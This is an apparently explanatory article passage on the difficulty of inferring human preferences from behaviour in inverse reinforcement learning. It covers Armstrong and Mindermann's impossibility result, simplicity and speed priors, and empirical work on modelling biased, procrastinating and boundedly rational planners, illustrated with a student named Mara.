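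That planner is artificial, but more natural planners also fit more than one goal. In a post on the same result, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an observer flips a switch, and then presses a second button until the observer flips it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. The agent's complete algorithm fits all three readings. Mara's phone may likewise override her wish to study, release her from a duty she never cared about, or change what she wants that evening.

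Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences. Some of it disappears if the learner can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if the person may be irrational, new environments don't necessarily help, because a suitable planner can reconcile whatever she does there with a wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's claim that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

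They measure the possible damage by regret, which is the best total reward anyone could have achieved minus the total that the assistant's policy achieves. Suppose the assistant follows a policy σ, which earns *V* under the reward *R*. Under the opposite reward, −*R*, it earns −*V*. If the best possible totals under the two rewards are *V*\*₊ and *V*\*₋, its regrets are

*V*\*₊ − *V* and *V*\*₋ + *V*.

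The assistant's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to *V*\*₊ + *V*\*₋ whatever policy it follows, so at least one of them is half that sum or more. The sum is also the regret of the worst possible policy under *R*. The theorem follows if we choose the *R* that makes this sum largest. For every policy the assistant could follow, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

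Suppose the exam reward gives +1 for an evening of studying and −1 for an evening of videos, and the assistant can decide how Mara spends each of the 20 evenings. The maximum regret is 40, when she gets the reverse of what she wants every time. If the assistant has her study on all 20 evenings, its regret is 0 if she wants to pass and 40 if she wants to fail. Ten evenings of each gives a regret of 20 in both cases, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret. Her past behaviour doesn't help, because both rewards are compatible with it.

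This statement covers only the worst case. It doesn't make the two rewards equally likely, and anyone with a sensible prior would consider the exam more likely. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives a proof along these lines. The published version credits the theorem to Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had proved it in 2017 for a learner whose reward signal may be corrupted.

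Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems, and the usual way around them is to give some hypotheses higher prior probability than others. A simplicity prior does that without requiring much knowledge about people.

### Three decompositions that fit perfectly

A degenerate decomposition reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, but its reward function contains no accurate information about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann build three such decompositions from the policy alone.

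The empty pair combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. In the greedy pair, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Mara does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both parts, so the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

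The same double negation works on any decomposition, including a reasonable one. In the exam pair, Mara wants to pass and chooses well except when her phone is near. In the reversed exam pair, she wants to fail and acts against this wish except on the four evenings when a nearby phone leads her to act on it. All five pairs predict the same 16 evenings of study and 4 of videos.

| Decomposition | Evenings on which Mara makes a mistake | Evenings on which an assistant maximising the reward has her study |
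|---|---|---|
| Exam pair | 4 | 20 |
| Empty pair | 0 | any number |
| Greedy pair | 0 | 16 |
| Anti-greedy pair | 20 | 4 |
| Reversed exam pair | 16 | 0 |

The empty pair is a simulation of the whole person with the goal left blank. In this small example the planner is only a list of 20 entries, but it could equally be a full simulation of her. An assistant that maximises a reward of zero everywhere has no reason to choose one action over another.

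The greedy pair models Mara as incapable of error. In a short talk, Armstrong said that under such explanations, every choice of our lives was "the absolute optimal decision we could have made". An assistant built on the greedy pair would try to preserve all of her habits, including the four evenings of videos.

A designer can use the middle column as a partial test. Under each of the three degenerate pairs, she is either never wrong or wrong every evening. If a model shows no variation in how well someone chooses, it probably has the wrong goal for her. But the reversed exam pair passes this test, because under it, as under the exam pair, she is wrong on some evenings and right on others.

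### Why the degenerate pairs are short

The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. The argument compares the complexity of every decomposition with that of the policy.

Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any decomposition that reproduces Mara's policy into a program that outputs the policy. So no such decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

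We can build the empty pair from that shortest program by wrapping it in a function that ignores its input and attaching a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, we write a reward that runs the policy and checks whether the action matches, then attach a planner that picks the action with the highest score, which takes a short loop in most programming languages. Adding two minus signs turns this into the anti-greedy pair. Each step adds the same few instructions however complicated Mara is.

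The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the policy, and no other pair is much shorter than it, so all three degenerate pairs are within a constant of the shortest possible decomposition. A reasonable pair and its reversal also have nearly the same length, because two minus signs convert one into the other. The prior favours the version with fewer minus signs, but which version that is depends on whether "maximise the score" or "minimise the cost" is shorter to write in the language, not on anything about Mara.

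"Within a constant" does not settle whether the prior favours the reasonable pair or the degenerate ones. Suppose a reasonable pair takes a million bits and is the shortest way of generating Mara's behaviour, while the wrapping takes 50 bits. The degenerate pairs are then only 0.005 percent longer, but the prior favours the reasonable pair over each of them by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. If instead the reasonable pair needs 500 bits more than the shortest program for the policy, the prior favours each degenerate pair over it by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁰. The proof covers both cases, and which one holds for real people depends on a further claim.

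### The part without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the shortest. They can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and a good one would nearly solve the original problem.

Their main argument concerns mistakes. A reasonable decomposition determines, for every situation, how much worse the person's choice is than the best one, and for real people this is a huge and irregular body of information. They cite experiments on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. Anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable decomposition has to include the size of that difference. In the degenerate pairs, the corresponding information is a single constant.

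But the complexity of a reasonable pair doesn't settle the question, because Mara's policy is complex too. A program that generates everything she would ever do must reproduce the effect of anchoring on what she would pay for chocolate and wine. The conjecture holds only if the reasonable pair contains information beyond what the policy contains, such as the fact that paying more because of a random number is an error while paying more for tastier chocolate is not.

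Human disagreement is better evidence for this extra information. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how someone assesses her own values. If informed judges can split the same behaviour differently, choosing one split adds information about the judge. Choosing among 1,000 equally simple splits takes about 10 bits. However, some of the judges may just be wrong, and the shortest program might show which.

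Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The best-known candidate, revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally. This history is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because a short rule can be hard to find.

Mara's case does not support the conjecture. "Studying is always better, and she chooses the worse option when the phone is near" is about as short as any of the degenerate pairs, since they all have to include the phone rule. Because she has only one regular lapse, a learner might well choose the exam pair. The conjecture is plausible because real people have hundreds of biases that overlap and vary in strength.

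### Objections to the argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the complexities they assign to a program differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a specially designed language the reasonable pair could be written as the single symbol 0, with every other pair extremely long. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations in short code, such as attaching a zero reward, applying a planner to a reward or inserting the minus signs. Ordinary programming languages qualify. The special language doesn't help a designer anyway, because building it requires already knowing the reasonable pair.

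A harder objection is that the argument seems to prove too much, since it would also apply to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and degenerate versions of that split are just as easy to build. For instance, the starting conditions could be empty and a single law could list every event.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares theories of preferences with theories of physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour relativity over the angels, but this doesn't matter in practice because both theories make the same predictions. Choosing between theories of preferences matters a great deal, because an AI system would maximise the preferences themselves, which the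 predictions leave open.

This explains why the ambiguity matters more for value learning, but it doesn't show that the simplest account of a person is wrong. A simplicity prior correctly favours relativity over relativity plus angels, because relativity alone is shorter. It would also model Mara correctly if her brain stored a reward function and passed it to a planner, because the shortest program for her behaviour would probably do the same. If Christiano is correct that human decisions come from many interacting processes, the shortest program probably doesn't separate the reward function from the planner, so someone has to add that separation, which takes extra bits.

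One NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that it made strong claims without experiments on people. The reviewer also noted that inverse reinforcement learning often performs well without recovering the true reward. That is correct for a system meant to do a task about as well as the expert. It is less reassuring for an assistant meant to correct Mara's mistakes, because the greedy pair reproduces her evenings perfectly, including her mistakes.

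Another reviewer found a gap in the mathematics. The submitted version tried to prove that the reasonable pair is longer by assuming that information about mistakes adds more than 5*C* bits to the policy, where *C* is a constant that limits the complexity of the basic operations. The reviewer called the 5 contrived and pointed out that the paper put no upper limit on *C*. If *C* is large, the assumption is very strong, and being "among the simplest" pairs means little. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted the reasons for thinking that information about mistakes is complex and raised the paper's score. The final version drops the attempted proof and presents the claim as a conjecture.

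Rohin Shah's introduction to Armstrong's post notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, while machine-learning systems rarely search through all programs for the shortest. They use regularisation, which penalises features such as large weights in a network. Shah regards the proof as only suggestive evidence that regularisation would fail too. A network's architecture could make the degenerate pairs harder or easier to represent than they are in a general programming language.

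Readers of the post suggested adding a few obvious facts. One said that he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. This seems to be enough to reject a reward that reverses his wishes and one that is zero everywhere. Armstrong replied that excluding a particular reward is easy because it takes at most one bit. But he expected very many other wrong rewards to be simpler than the right one, so a designer who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right one by hand. The commenter was not persuaded and thought a large set of ordinary examples might be enough. Neither tested this. Armstrong also said he no longer saw the result as a reason to abandon inverse reinforcement learning and wanted to find a way around it.

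### Charging for running time

Program length doesn't measure how much computing time the greedy pair wastes. To choose an action, the planner uses the reward to score every option, and each score requires running the whole simulation of Mara. With 100 options, the simulation runs 100 times, though a single run would give the same answer. A prior that also penalizes computing time, often called a speed prior, might therefore exclude the greedy pair.

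Speed priors, which favour fast programs, might also be better at finding the mechanism a brain really uses, because brains are slow and have to act in time.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways of charging for time. Let *l*(*p*) and *l*(*R*) be the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward, and *t* the number of steps they take when run together. The two measures are the smallest achievable values of

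*Kt* = *l*(*p*) + *l*(*R*) + log *t*

and

*KT* = *l*(*p*) + *l*(*R*) + *t*.

If the logarithm is to base 2, *Kt* adds one bit whenever the running time doubles, so a simulation that takes a billion steps adds about 30 bits under *Kt* and a billion bits under *KT*. *Kt* therefore does very little to discourage detailed simulations, while *KT* discourages them very strongly.

Neither measure affects the empty pair. Its planner does not use the reward, so it takes about as long to run as the fastest suitable program for the policy. Every other decomposition has to produce the same policy, so none can be much faster. If the time penalty forces the learner to use a faster, cruder model of Mara, the empty pair can contain that model instead.

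The greedy pair does incur a penalty. Under *Kt* it is small, about 1 bit for Mara's two options and 7 bits for 100. Under *KT*, a second run of a billion-step simulation adds another billion bits. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward's source code instead of only querying it for scores. The reward program has a recognisable form: run this policy, then return 1 if the action matches. The modified planner first checks for that form. If the form is there, the planner runs the policy once and returns the answer. If not, it searches through the options as before. Its output matches the greedy planner's for every reward, but for this one it runs the policy once instead of many times. The anti-greedy pair can use the same method.

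The proof is only a sketch, and the part about the greedy pairs assumes that planners can read source code. A designer could forbid that, and the greedy pairs would then score high under *KT*. The empty pair needs no such assumption, so one degenerate decomposition still scores as low under this stricter measure as it did before.

Penalizing computation time may also count against the reasonable pair. A planner that works out how tonight's reading affects an exam in three weeks takes more steps than a rule that checks where the phone is, so a speed prior would tend to replace deliberation with habits that give the same result. Even if the learner did find the mechanism in Mara's brain, it would still have to decide which parts are her goal and which are her way of pursuing it.

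Another approach is to limit the complexity of the planner or the reward separately. Limiting only the reward fails because nothing is simpler than the zero reward in the empty pair, and limiting only the planner fails because the greedy planner is a short loop. Some people have therefore suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs.

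Armstrong and Mindermann satisfy this requirement by dividing the situations in two. Suppose friends are in town on 10 of Mara's 20 kinds of evening. On those ten, the reward is zero, and the planner ignores it and follows a list. On the other ten, the planner is greedy, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does. The planner and the reward now each hold half of the policy, so the pair qualifies. An assistant using it would have no preference about half of her evenings and would preserve her habits on the rest. There may be a simpler pair that qualifies, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler. They add that most such requirements are proposed to escape the theorem, not because of an understanding of planners and rewards. Nothing about people suggests that their goals and their ways of falling short should be equally complicated.

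### Efficient models need not be human ones

A designer could ask for the best forecasts a small, fast model can make, rather than exact reproduction. People describe each other in terms of wants and beliefs partly because they can't simulate each other's neurons, so a machine with similar limits might come to use the same description.

In *The artificial intentional stance*, Charlie Steiner doubts that preferring simple or fast models would lead a machine to model humans in terms of what they want. He argues that humans may well talk about wants because it is efficient, but that other descriptions could be equally efficient. The range of workable descriptions is at least as wide as the range of psychological theories people have used. It could be wider still for a machine, which could end up with an inhuman model of humans.

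For example, a small model might describe Mara by two numbers, one for how readily she switches to a new activity and one for how long she stays with the current one. It could predict her evenings well with very little computation. It would represent both studying and watching videos as activities she has trouble leaving, but it would not represent her desire to pass. An assistant using this model to help her could make her switch more or less often, but the model would not indicate which she would prefer.

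Steiner's post argues against assuming that efficiency will lead to human concepts, but it offers no experiment or proof that it can't. Efficiency might favour a concept like wanting in a machine that has to predict people across many kinds of situation. Even then, that concept could differ from ours in the cases that matter to an assistant, such as whether a particular action counts as a lapse.

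### Two different failures

In the crossover calculation, the simulation came out ahead because it predicted better. Here the rival models predict equally well, so their relative probability never changes, as Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*.

The two failures need different remedies. A designer can hold off a simulation by collecting less data, limiting the model's size or accepting less accurate forecasts. None of these measures separates the exam pair from the greedy pair, because the greedy pair can be built around a policy of any size and accuracy. Forecast errors also give some warning of the first failure, since they show that the goal-shaped model has left something out, but a learner that has settled on a degenerate pair may make no such errors.

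*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* traces the difference to purpose. People adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards something to predict it, so they can judge the stance by how well it predicts. A value learner attributes preferences to Mara so that it can satisfy them, and a description that is excellent for predicting her can be useless for that. A designer who uses simplicity to choose between theories can test the choice with later forecasts, but forecasts can't test a choice between preferences that predict the same behaviour.

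### What remains when the planner is known

All this assumes that any planner is possible. Later work has examined how much ambiguity remains when the designer commits to a particular planner or a narrow family of planners.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a soft-optimal planner, which is a Boltzmann-rational planner that accounts for its own randomness in later choices. Even with this planner fixed, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential". A potential gives each situation a number, and the learner can add the expected change in that number to the reward for every action without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose the learner gives Mara 5 extra points for setting off to the library and takes them away when she leaves it. The changes cancel over time, so her predicted choices stay the same. But if the library closes, the reward for setting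 off remains, and an assistant might send her to a locked door. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers each have conventions for choosing one reward from those that fit the behaviour.

This situation is called *partial identifiability*, and it varies from planner to planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly which rewards remain possible under each of the field's most common planners. It also gives precise conditions for how far a person can depart from each planner before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward.

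*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but may differ in how far ahead they look. The only unknown in each expert's planner is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the expert gives to later rewards. The researchers tried all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Across the domains they designed, only the true combination allowed any reward to reproduce the experts' behaviour. But with demonstrations from only two experts in a toy domain, every combination had a reward that fitted perfectly, and about 40 percent of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

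Watching more experts could settle the question in that case because the planners differed only in how far ahead they looked. If the learner can assume any planner, it can explain each new expert's behavior as a new kind of irrationality.

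## Allowing only models in which the person pursues a goal

A simplicity prior lowers the weight of models the designer doesn't want, and the strictest remedy sets that weight to zero. The designer specifies a set of planners and a set of reward functions, and the learner considers only planner-reward pairs from those sets. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a whole-person simulation excluded this way keeps zero probability however well it predicts the person's behavior. In every model that remains, *R* is a separate object that the planning code can read.

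The listed planners have to produce different behaviour for different rewards. Requiring only a goal component would still allow the indifferent planner, which has one. The rewards need limits too. If Mara's reward function can take any value on each of her 20 evenings, allowing a perfectly rational planner still allows the greedy pair, in which the reward function rewards whatever she does.

Suppose instead that the reward is a single number, the amount by which she prefers studying to videos, and that it is the same every evening. A learner with a Boltzmann planner sees her study on 16 evenings out of 20, correctly infers that the number is positive, and treats the four lapses as noise. But if her phone had been near on 12 evenings, she would have studied on only 8, and the same learner would have inferred that she prefers videos.

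Zero weights also change what the learner's confidence means. The probabilities of the remaining pairs add up to 1 even if all of them describe Mara badly. A posterior of 99 percent therefore means only that one pair is much more probable than the others on the list, though every pair on it may be wrong.

### Noise and temptation

If the planner is assumed to be perfectly rational, one evening of watching videos rules out the exam reward completely. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but only random ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A learner that models only random mistakes will infer that this person likes smoking, and will forecast their behavior well.

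Their remedy is a longer list of planners. All of them choose actions with Boltzmann noise, and some also discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. Yet it prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), a preference that will reverse on day 30.

A "Naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind. It sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the short route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A "Sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A third type doesn't discount at all. Each type can have full knowledge or false beliefs, such as about which restaurants are open. The learner infers the type, the beliefs, the discount rate, the noise and the preferences together.

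A lapse is then evidence about what the agent values. If a Naive agent heads for the cafe but ends up with donuts, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, or it would not have headed there. But it can't value the cafe much more, or it would have walked past the donut shop.

Evans and his co-authors compared these inferences with those of people. In the first experiment, 120 people saw a walker go to the cafe twice and then either give in at the donut shop or take the detour. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and rated the ones about temptation highest. In the second, 31 people saw only the lapse and 40 saw only the detour, and they weren't told what the walker knew. They wrote their own explanations, and the three most plausible kinds were the same for them as for the model. False beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation, which produces these walks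 only for a narrow range of preferences.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the people agreed. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The split of 27 people to 23 is weak evidence that people draw the same conclusion as the model, but it suggests that many of them don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite.

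The walkers were fictional, so they had no true preferences for the model to recover. The experiments test whether the model interprets behaviour as people do, and the paper lists finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### False beliefs about how the world works

People also make mistakes because they misjudge what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) modelled a user whose choices are nearly optimal for the world as she imagines it. They first used her actions on tasks with known goals to estimate how she thinks her actions affect the world, then used that estimate to infer what she wants on new tasks.

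One training task is not enough, because a learner could explain anything the user does there by supposing that she expects every action to take her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks that had to share one set of imagined rules, and also tried a prior that keeps those rules close to the real ones. In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover a misguided user's reward, but succeeded when given the imagined rules. Learning the rules and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the rules first.

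They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. The fitted rules described a slower game than the real one, which matches how players seemed to underestimate gravity. An assistant used these rules to work out where each key press was meant to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and they went from 18 actions a minute to 84.

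The assistance lowered the craft's average speed by 30 percent. Because the study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, it can't show how much of the improvement came from slowing the game down. The assistant also inferred the next position the human players were aiming for, not a reward, and reaching that position is a much smaller goal than the ones value learning is meant to infer.

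Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that players may also have understood the physics but found it too hard to plan with. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* examines this possibility using planners that rely on a simplified picture of the task. In a grid world, a learner that inferred both the picture and the reward did better than one that inferred only the reward, and its conclusions were much closer to those of human participants.

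### Planners that stop searching

Even someone with correct beliefs and no temptations can fail because she didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this with a planner that explores a limited, randomly drawn number of possible situations, about 40 on average with its main settings. The planner then follows the most promising partial plan and searches again when that plan runs out. In a maze where each key opens one door, such an agent may use its only key to get closer to a gem, then find that it can no longer reach the gem. A learner that models the agent with this planner can still infer that the agent wanted the gem.

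In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search model's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. The Boltzmann model did badly when an agent turned back, because random noise makes undoing a step fairly likely whatever the goal.

The accuracy results favour the limited-search planner less clearly. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path. One Boltzmann version sampled situations at random to compute its policies, while the other was given all the paths in advance, which no real assistant could have.

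| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann, random sampling | Boltzmann, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting network attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The random-sampling version failed outside the taxi task mainly because it ran out of computation. The other version avoided that problem, and with it Boltzmann noise identified the final goal at least as well as limited search did, even though the limited-search planner had generated the inefficient paths. Limited search gave the true goal a high probability earlier. Halfway through the block-spelling paths, that probability averaged 0.83, compared with 0.29 for Boltzmann noise.

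Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method when its assumptions about planning were wrong. With 30 paths from each of five human players, it ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the mazes and 73 percent with the blocks. But when simulated block-stackers judged their distance from the goal by a cruder rule than the learner assumed, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent. The researchers attribute part of such losses to the behaviour becoming so erratic that any method would struggle.

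In all these tasks, the true goal was on a list of at most 20 goals, but a real person's goal may not be on any list a designer writes.

### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans show how a missing planner can affect the inferred goal. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working has a utility of −1, and finishing earns her a reward *R*, which shrinks slightly the later she finishes. A rational agent would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the ninth.

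Hyperbolic discounting can produce this delay in someone who cares about the paper. Suppose *R* is 4 and arrives two days after she does the work, and *k* is 1. Working today is worth 4/3 − 1, or 0.33. Working tomorrow looks better, at 4/4 − 1/2, or 0.5. If she is Naive, she puts the work off until tomorrow, and the next morning her two options have the same values again. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she writes the paper because 0.33 is better than nothing.

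Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two learners. One modeled her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first learner assigned a very high probability to *R* being less than the cost of the work, meaning that Alice did not care about the paper. The second never assigned this a high probability.

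When Alice finally worked, the first learner's estimate of *R* returned to roughly where it had started. The learner could explain her behaviour only as mostly noise, and noisy behaviour is weak evidence about a goal. So after nine days it had learned almost nothing, and for several of those days an assistant built on it would have had good statistical grounds for dropping the paper from her calendar.

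The longer list of mistakes also makes goals harder to infer. Someone who really doesn't care about a paper waits for six days, just as a procrastinator does, so a learner that allows for procrastination needs more evidence to recognise that she doesn't care. Each further type of mistake on the list makes another set of goals compatible with the same behaviour.

Discounting is only one of many things a model of a person can leave out. Steinhardt and Evans describe a man who walks to a cafe, unaware that it has already closed. A learner that assumes he has full knowledge would infer that he likes walking. Similarly, a learner that assumes perfect memory would infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. Steinhardt and Evans also ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has performed an action. An off-the-shelf program that labels actions in video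 would decide this before any inference about his goals began.

### Which errors each planner tolerates

Since every list leaves something out, designers need to know which omissions matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses this question for the three standard planners. It considers a learner with unlimited data that assumes one planner while the person uses another. The learner infers a reward that makes the assumed planner reproduce the person's behaviour.

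They use two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because real systems seldom find the optimal policy.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
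| Boltzmann | Any pattern of noise in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong value of α |
| Soft-optimal | Behaviour this planner would also produce for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row explains much of the success of Boltzmann rationality. The model works even when a person's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula, as with someone who chooses at random one time in ten and is otherwise perfect. The row also shows why Mara's phone causes trouble. On the four evenings when it is near, her most likely action is the worse one, and the Boltzmann planner can't handle that kind of error.

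With any of the three planners, a learner can infer the wrong goal if it assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to, except in worlds where actions change nothing. Skalse and Abate prove this for a broad class of planners, and it should apply to many planners learned from data. Suppose a student is indifferent between a free evening and an evening of revision, which is less enjoyable by 1 unit but brings a benefit in an exam 20 days away. If her daily discount factor is 0.9, the benefit must be worth about 8.2 units to her. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers about 1.2. Both values fit her indifference, but they lead to different predictions about the night before the exam, when she would turn down a concert worth 3 units and the learner would predict that she goes.

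### How large the errors become

Proving that the inferred reward is wrong doesn't show how wrong it is. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a bound on its error. They describe a reward by a vector of parameters θ and measure the assumed planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting the person with that planner instead of the true one.

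Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any data and any assumed planner. In every such case, there is a person whose behaviour differs from the planner's by as little as you like in every situation, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, yet the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by adjusting her behaviour only at the recorded actions. For example, she might be very likely to steer at exactly 14.2 degrees but very unlikely to steer at 14.3. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are probably not like this.

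Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that both the true and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes her switch back. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) *D*,

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ\* the true one, *D* the average divergence over the situations the person visits, and *c* a constant that is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Halving *D* halves the bound on the squared error, so better planners should give better rewards. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with human players, small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the reward. The assumption does not always hold, though, and they give a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

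Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two parameter vectors is a poor guide to whether it is safe to maximise one reward in place of the other. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far but leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure ignores scale and runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1.

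Suppose a person faces a single choice between two options, prefers the first by 0.01, and chooses like a Boltzmann planner with α = 2. She picks the first option 50.5 percent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.5 percent, the learner infers that she prefers the second option by 0.01. Hong and colleagues measure squared error, which is 0.0004 here. The distance used by Skalse and Abate is 1, the maximum. The second figure is more relevant to an assistant that will pursue the inferred reward as far as it can. But the example is extreme, because the same mistake about a near-tie would add little to the distance if the reward also included strong preferences elsewhere.

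Skalse and Abate also object that the data rarely single out one best-fitting reward, as the earlier result assumes, and they call its log-concavity assumption opaque. Their main theorem gives an exact condition that needs neither assumption. Suppose the assumed planner identifies the ranking of policies when it is correct. Then the error stays below a threshold ε if and only if the person behaves exactly as that planner would for some reward within ε of her true one. A quirk is therefore harmless when it looks like a slight change of taste. Mara's lapses look like a strong taste for videos on four evenings, and no reward close to her true one would make a Boltzmann planner behave that way.

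The bound on the reward error doesn't apply to her either. It guarantees that this error is small when the planner's error is small, but a plain Boltzmann planner with the exam reward predicts the evenings she spends on her phone very badly.

### When the inferred reward carries over

Even under the right planner *f*, a reward may be only partially identifiable, meaning that the behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates. Two rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂ belong to the same set when the planner maps them to the same behaviour, that is, when *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂).

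For the Boltzmann and soft-optimal planners, Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that the members of a set differ in only two ways. They can differ by bonuses that cancel over time, like the potential in the library example. They can also differ in how they distribute reward among the possible results of the same action, since the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

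Suppose Mara's bus reaches the exam hall 90 percent of the time and breaks down the other 10. Her choices reveal only the average reward for taking the bus. An average of 0.9 could mean 1 for arriving and 0 for breaking down, or 0 for arriving and 9 for breaking down. While the bus's reliability stays the same, both lead to the same predictions and advice. If the bus starts breaking down half the time, the trip is worth 0.5 under the first and 4.5 under the second, and an assistant using the second would strongly favor putting her on it. If the bus had never broken down, the reward for a breakdown could be any number.

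An inferred reward is therefore safe to reuse in a new setting when the same actions are best there under every candidate in its set. This holds when Mara starts somewhere else, as long as her actions still have the same effects and the discount factor stays the same. It may not hold when the effects of her actions change. A potential is harmless if it depends on arriving, since closing the library also removes the bonus for reaching it. In the earlier library example, the learner had attached the bonus to setting off, so the bonus remained after the library closed.

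Prior assumptions can shrink the set. For instance, a designer who requires that the reward depend only on where the person ends up rules out the reward that values breakdowns only on the way to an exam. The data can help too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer the way people trade one type of mistake against another from yes-or-no decisions they make with incomplete information. More uncertain decisions make that preference easier to identify, and under suitable conditions a learner can recover it exactly even from people who decide suboptimally.

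A new environment can magnify a small remaining difference between the learned and the true reward. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards because an assistant's performance can't be bounded without knowing the environment it will work in.

### Does the goal exist before the learner looks for it?

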